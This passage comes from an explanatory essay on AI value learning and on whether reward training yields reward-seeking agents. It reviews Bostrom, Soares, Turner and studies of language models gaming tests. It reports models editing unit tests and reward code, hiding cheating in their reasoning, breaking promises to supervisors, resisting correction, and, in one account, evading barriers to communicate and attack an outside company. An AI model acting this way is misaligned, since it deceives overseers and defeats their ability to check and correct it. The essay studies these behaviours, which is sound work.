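Bostrom also considered building a machine out of many agents that police one another. A few agents would receive each enhancement first, and the others would check that it had not corrupted them. A larger scheme would have one police agent for every two workers, one superior officer for every two police agents, and so on upwards. There would then be at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 overseer per worker, so supervision would at most double the computing needed. He thought this worth exploring with both emulations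 and artificial agents. But artificial agents might lack the fear, pride and remorse that make human institutions predictable, and might coordinate a revolt without communicating. More agents also mean more ways for the arrangement to go wrong.

### The sealed envelope

Bostrom thought value learning, which he based on Dewey's formula, might prove ideal. In his example, someone writes down a description of some values and seals it in an envelope. The machine's final goal is to realize, as far as possible, the values described in the envelope. The machine's beliefs about what this goal requires change as it learns, but the goal itself stays the same, so the designers don't have to replace it later, as they would with scaffolding.

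The machine hasn't read the note, but it can guess what goal is written there. From what it knows of people and their writings, it would think reducing injustice a more likely goal than covering every lake with plastic shopping bags. It also has a strong reason to find out more, because it can pursue almost any goal better once it knows what the goal is.

Uncertainty can also make the machine cautious. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent probability to the note being about human welfare and 30 per cent to it being about something that needs no people, such as proving theorems. Turning the planet into computers at once would be worth 1 if the note is about theorems and 0 if it is about welfare, for an average of 0.3. If finding out what the note says first would sacrifice a tenth of the achievable value in either case, that option is worth 0.9. With these invented figures, the machine would convert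 the planet at once only if it put the probability of human welfare below 10 per cent. Bostrom stated the same condition without numbers, writing that the machine has to assign a high enough probability to values that involve human welfare.

The goal has to refer to the note as it was at a particular time. Otherwise the machine could replace the note with a goal that is already met, such as that every whole number should have a larger one. The time also needs a careful definition, since a machine that defines time by a certain clock could change it by moving the hands. Real values are not written on a piece of paper, so the machine would probably have to infer them from things such as human brains. The designer would then need to specify what makes one reading of that evidence correct.

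*Superintelligence 21*, the guide to the next part of the chapter, illustrates how value learning differs from reinforcement learning. An owner keeps telling a machine that certain actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something else it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable. One reader objected that "whatever makes the owner say it" would fit the training data just as well. The reply was that a value learner believes the label is caused by the quality it cares about. That answers the objection for a machine that already has this belief, but Everitt and Hutter later found that the designer has to build in some such assumption.

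Yudkowsky had proposed a machine of this kind in 2001. It would seek some property *F*, unknown to it at first, and treat its programmers' statements about friendliness as evidence about *F* that was probably right but could be wrong. If a programmer made a typing error, the machine would try to work out what he had meant to type.

Bostrom also reported two ideas, which he called half-baked, for avoiding a direct definition of human values. One, from Paul Christiano, was to collect a large amount of data on how one person responds to different inputs and take the simplest mathematical model that fits it. The machine's goal would be whatever that modelled person would choose if given unlimited computing power to think it over. Nobody would have to calculate the model, only define it exactly, and the machine could reason about what it implied.

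The "Hail Mary" approach, named after a desperate long pass in American football, would have the machine do what it thinks superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want. This fails if every civilization relies on it, since at least one has to solve the problem properly. Bostrom (2014) returned to the approach that December in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describing it as less ideal but possibly easier to carry out.

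### What value learning still lacked

The research institute MIRI, where Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Soares worked, made value learning part of its programme, and its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls a solution "vital". Soares described how much was still missing. He imagined a machine that models the world, rates possible outcomes and adjusts those ratings when it receives labelled examples.

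Such a machine might disable its own learning to protect its current ratings. Soares wrote that nobody yet had a complete proposal for a machine that would reliably accept correction.

He illustrated de Blanc's problem of ontological crises with a machine that makes diamond. Its programmers write a tool that finds carbon atoms in its model of the world, but the machine then adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so every outcome scores the same. The machine's choices would then depend on the tiny remaining probability that indivisible carbon atoms exist.

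A machine can also learn the wrong thing from examples. Soares repeats a story, also told by Muehlhauser and Helm, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did very well, but then someone noticed that all the tank pictures came from a day with different weather, and that the network was recognizing sunshine. The two versions differ on which day was sunny, and Soares calls the story a parable. A careful machine could ask its programmers about features its examples leave open, but it would have to know which ones matter. Soares imagined one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about altitude, so that the programmers have stopped paying attention by the time it asks whether happy people need brains.

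A machine with a good model of people might know to ask about brains first. But if it rates outcomes by its operator's preferences, it may gain by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Designers can't forbid it to influence the operator, because any question has some influence. The machine also can't rely on what the operator prefers to *observe*. In Soares's example, the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The machine could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who believed the report might prefer what they observed to a true report without the extra money.

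### Critics of the single fixed goal

Richard Loosemore rejected the whole picture of a machine that maximizes an explicit goal. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked scenarios such as one in which a machine told to maximize human happiness puts everyone on a drip. He argued that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete, and that its programmers would tell it the drip was obviously the result of a design error. In his view, the scenario works only if the machine answers "I don't care" and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and cited the Golem Genie's literal-mindedness as a clear case. He thought a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were not would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

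A critic online replied that neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser believed such a doctrine. Loosemore answered in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that, at the workshop where he presented the paper, Omohundro had accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the designs they were all discussing.

The scenarios don't depend on the doctrine, whatever Omohundro conceded. A chess program can be wrong about the best move and should take account of evidence that it is, but its owner's remark that he would rather play draughts is not such evidence. Similarly, the nanny can allow for error about every fact and still calculate that the drip scores highest by its utility function. It can learn from the programmers' protest what they meant, but its utility function doesn't refer to what they meant. For a value learner, the protest would be evidence about the goal itself. Loosemore's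 argument is therefore a better reason to build value learners than to think that other machines would become safe by themselves.

Loosemore also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a machine might rewire its programmers' brains so that they approve of its code. He asked why a machine that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. This is a fair objection to a machine with a rule against acting without permission, but the machine in the passage he was answering has a preference for its programmers to be as satisfied as possible, and rewiring them could serve that preference very well.

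As an alternative, Loosemore proposed "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The machine's motives would also be spread across many constraints, so no single badly written goal could ruin it. He noted that nobody had built a logic-based machine with general human-level intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive were all swarm systems. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that an advanced machine must have an explicit utility function. It is a weaker argument for safety, since people can become addicted to drugs and can be cruel.

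In an essay published by IEET, Ben Goertzel thought Loosemore's reasoning applied most clearly to machines of roughly human intelligence that people had raised with a particular set of values, and less clearly to vastly superhuman ones.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 20* quotes at length, expected that getting AI to understand ordinary human ethics would be one of the field's easier problems. He thought Bostrom had the difficulty backwards, because Bostrom assumed that AI would master vision but used the complexity of vision to suggest that values might be almost impossible to program. A machine that was good at manipulating people would need to understand their ethics anyway, and Davis saw no technical obstacle to having it follow the morality it understood. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who were already dead, so that the machine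 could not change their minds, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

Davis's rule is a simple form of value learning. One reader of the guide pointed out that a machine told to consult "the people described in these books" could rewrite the books. Another answered that designers could avoid this by making the goal refer to the people themselves, though that brings back the problem of the envelope. A third thought that past moral standards would give poor guidance on questions that a far more advanced civilization would raise.

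Soares argued, against Davis, that a machine could understand what its designers intended and still not do it. People, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without regret. Bostrom also distinguished understanding from obedience, and added that designers would ideally need to install the right motive before the machine understood human concepts, while it was still too weak to resist.

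Davis has turned out to be largely right about understanding. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that current AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing at the start of their training, so they have to grasp ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This removes much of the timing problem, because designers no longer have to specify a motive for a machine that can't yet represent it, but they still have to give the machine that motive. Yudkowsky later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* denying that he had ever expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that his point was about how much complexity people would have to get a machine to *want*.

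Christiano proposed an agent with no goals about the future. *Superintelligence 21* describes an agent called Arthur, who estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't try to raise Hugh's later ratings, so he has no reason of his own to plan to take over whatever records them. He could still do something harmful if Hugh's considered judgement was poor or Arthur's estimate of it was wrong. He may also be less capable than an agent with a goal, because in chess he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist.

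## Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Bostrom assumed that a reinforcement learning agent's final goal stays reward however long it trains. Dewey, like Ring and Orseau, wrote that goal into his agents' decision rules. Engineers who train a neural network by reward adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it earns more reward. They don't write a goal into the network, so it could end up aiming at reward, at the task, or at something else that accompanied both during training.

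### What reward does to a network

In policy-gradient training, the network takes in a description of the situation and gives each possible action a probability. The training program picks an action at random according to those probabilities, carries it out and obtains a reward *r*. It then changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, and α is a small step size. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. In a language model, an action is the next piece of text, and a grader, often an automated program, scores the finished answer.

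The reward is used only after the action, to scale the change to the network's weights. AIXI perceives its reward in every cycle, but a network trained this way may never receive the reward as an input. When training ends, the rewards stop and the network keeps acting according to its weights.

Suppose a cleaning robot picks up litter half the time, wanders about the rest of the time, and presses its own reward button once in a million tries. Litter earns 1, wandering 0 and the button 100. For simplicity, the robot has one adjustable score for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. With a step size of 0.1, one successful pick-up raises the probability of picking up litter from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. Averaged over everything the robot might do, the change in the score of action *i* is

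$$\alpha\, \pi_i\, (r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the action's present probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the robot's average reward. The average push towards litter is about 2,500 times the push towards the button, although the button pays a hundred times as much, because the robot almost never presses it.

The outcome depends on chance, though, and can differ greatly from the average. The robot will probably go hundreds of thousands of tries without pressing the button, but at these settings a single press would raise the probability of another from one in a million to about 77 per cent.

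### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued from this mechanism that capable agents trained by reward will probably not have reward as their main goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The definition includes agents with no concept of reward, such as a robot that has merely fallen into the habit of pressing its reward button. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world.

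One of his examples is a person eating pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if the person was already having them. In the same way, training a robot to clear up litter strengthens whatever routines it uses to notice and grab it.

The robot may later work out what the button does. Turner argues that by then it will already care about litter, and will judge pressing the button on that basis. It can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves litter on the floor, so it refuses, much as Gandhi refuses the pill.

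Turner also rejects the argument that since training selects for agents that get reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people have that goal. If picking up litter always brings reward in training, selecting for reward selects equally for picking up litter. He accepts that AIXI would kill its users and wirehead, but he knows of no reason to think real trained systems approach AIXI.

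There is evidence that training can give an agent an aim that is neither the reward nor the task. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right through the level instead of going for the coin.

Turner's argument about the button depends on timing. A robot that presses the button by accident before it cares much about litter may keep pressing it. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do, but the designers have to take that precaution because training doesn't provide it. A footnote to the essay quotes Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. The supervisor would lose control of the reward channel in that case too.

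### Why training might favour reward-seekers anyway

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expected training to select for systems that choose this way over time. He thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

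Lukas Finnveden added that graders are never perfect, so an AI whose answers are rated by people can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out which answer they will rate highest. Steve Byrnes answered that other features of the training method could outweigh this slight advantage. He also thought that an agent that came to want the task early on might, once it was smart and self-aware, avoid the experiences that would change what it wanted.

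How much a slight advantage matters depends on where the network starts. If the grader misjudges one task in fifty, pleasing the grader earns 1 on average and doing the task properly earns 0.98. With these strategies as the two actions under the average rule above, and again a step size of 0.1, a network that starts out pleasing the grader 1 per cent of the time will do so half the time after about 27,000 updates. A network that starts at one in a million needs about 250 million updates. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that Christiano could be right about the direction of the pressure and Turner about a network that begins with no thoughts of reward.

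Before any training by reward, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Training by reward can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case, and he later accepted that it made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

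Whether an agent wants reward also depends on the algorithm. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the essayist gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearly true of programs that, like AIXI, search for the plan with the highest predicted future reward.

A system may also seek reward as a means to another goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already distinguished the objective used in training from the one the trained system pursues, and one of its authors commented that Turner's basic point was implicit there. The paper described a system that earns high reward to stop training from changing its real goal. Such a system would behave well only while training, or the threat of it, continued.

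### Cheating on tests

In most of the cheating that researchers have seen in language models, the model exploits a flaw in a test but does not tamper with the scoring process that determines its reward. It may do this without caring about reward.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the set-up of its tasks. The models showed they knew users would not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. This behavior fits Soares's warning that a machine could understand what its designers intended and still not do it.

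METR also tried different instructions, and Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The rate of cheating was 80 per cent both with the original instructions and when the instructions said not to cheat. It was 70 per cent when they said not to "reward hack", and 95 per cent when they asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one early set of tasks in 2026. The software company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The auditor classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often.

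None of this establishes that the models want reward. When METR tests a model after training, the model receives no reward and its weights don't change, so a model that cared only about reward would gain nothing by cheating, unless it mistook the test for training. A habit strengthened by training, or a desire to see tests passed, would explain the behaviour at least as well. Exploiting a flawed measure also doesn't require training by reward. Rogero gives the example of a program that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays, partly by recognizing scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common.

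### Altering the reward process

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an early test of whether a language model would tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit a file presented as the code that computed its reward.

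Over roughly 33,000 trials, the model edited its reward less than once in every 700. A model without the special training never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the first model to stop gaming the earlier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Minor cheating can therefore lead to tampering that no one trained for. But a reward maximizer of the kind Ring and Orseau described would tamper far more often than Denison's model, which had access to the file and almost always left it unchanged.

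Tampering is much more common where training has directly rewarded it. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its results with the right answers. In much coding training these tests determine the reward, so a model that edits them is altering the process that computes its reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

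The prediction that barriers would fail against more capable machines has also come true in at least one case. According to Rogero, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI found out in July 2026, when the system crashed. The company withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they got onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

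This is close to what critics of reward signals had feared, since the models bypassed the barriers between them and a high score. But they seem to have been looking for ways to pass their tests, and nothing in Rogero's account suggests that they tried to set the reward itself and then protect it indefinitely. An agent that badly wanted to pass a test could have behaved the same way.

### What else a model learns when it cheats

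In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reward on coding tasks where those methods worked. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other misconduct, including deceiving people, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human ratings removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

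A pure reward maximizer would sabotage research only if that brought it more reward. The result fits better with Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever tendencies produced the rewarded act, since those tendencies may be much broader than the act.

One of Anthropic's remedies points to the same conclusion. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but showed less of the other misconduct. The reward alone therefore did not determine what the model became, because the effect of rewarding cheating also depended on how the instructions described it. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the remedy works, and that later research has found gaps in it.

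Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to frame a colleague, the same small model did so 65 per cent of the time after one training run and 39 per cent after another that differed only in its random seed. The largest model showed little increase in misconduct, and in one version of the experiment its overall misconduct score fell.

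In two of the four models, the documents about cheating increased misconduct before any training by reward. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. Some of the effect may therefore come from what a model reads about cheating rather than from the reward.

### Do models follow the grader?

A model that wants to do what its developers intend and one that wants its grader's approval will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook pages, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy read that graders reward a compact way of building lists in code while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other copy read the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy uses the compact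 style, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader for, user against}) - R(\text{grader against, user for})$$

A large positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs into training documents because a model might suspect a trick if it read them in its instructions. They included another party whose wishes conflicted with the grader's because a helpful model that learned only what the grader wanted might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

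They applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. The models' preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

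In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not complete its task without it. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding completed tasks and the other honesty. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
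|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. So the documents changed its behaviour mainly when they convinced it that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise more reliably than the early version did, but its honesty depended on a belief about grading that might not last outside training.

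The two Redwood models that edited their tests provide a check on the method. Training to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The fictional documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest the models had learned a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

This is the strongest evidence so far that training by reward can move a model towards the goal assumed in the 2011 papers. It comes from a single training run on mostly short programming tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. It also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

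These tests also never offered the model reward for doing nothing. A model that writes code in the grader's favourite style might not want a button that rewarded it for writing no code. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other aims that training could favour for similar reasons, such as having each individual action reinforced, or being deployed. A model that wanted to be deployed could please the grader in all of these tests and still avoid wireheading, because nobody would deploy a model that had stopped working.

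### Looking inside the models

Researchers also look for signs of reward-seeking in a model's written reasoning and internal activity. Using a monitor that reads internal activity, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, steering the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore helped the model score well, though training by reward doesn't require a network to represent its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, treats these as findings about awareness of grading and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

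A model's written reasoning is harder to rely on. Developers can have another AI check it for cheating, but Rogero reports that including these checks in the training signal can lead a model to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating, so a model that never mentions its grader may just have learned not to mention it. When a model does write about getting a high reward, it may only mean doing the task well.

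Reward may not be the main influence on a model's behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* attributes most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to their early training on text and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The finding surprised the researchers, who do not extend it to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

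### The half that nobody has tested

None of these language models had an explicit utility function of the kind that Dewey and Hibbard proposed. The models do not rank their plans with the grading program that trainers run, though it may look like a utility function because it assigns a number to each answer. The models acquired whatever aims they have in training, and researchers have to infer those aims from behaviour and internal activity.

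The cheating is therefore evidence about training by reward, but it doesn't show whether a written utility function would have been safer. A machine that used such a function to rank its plans, based on its own model of the world, might leave its tests alone. But it might also match a term such as "working program" to the test report and falsify the report, like the hospital agent that valued the patient's chart. The closest experiments to a direct comparison still use toy worlds, such as Everitt and Hutter's 20-state model.
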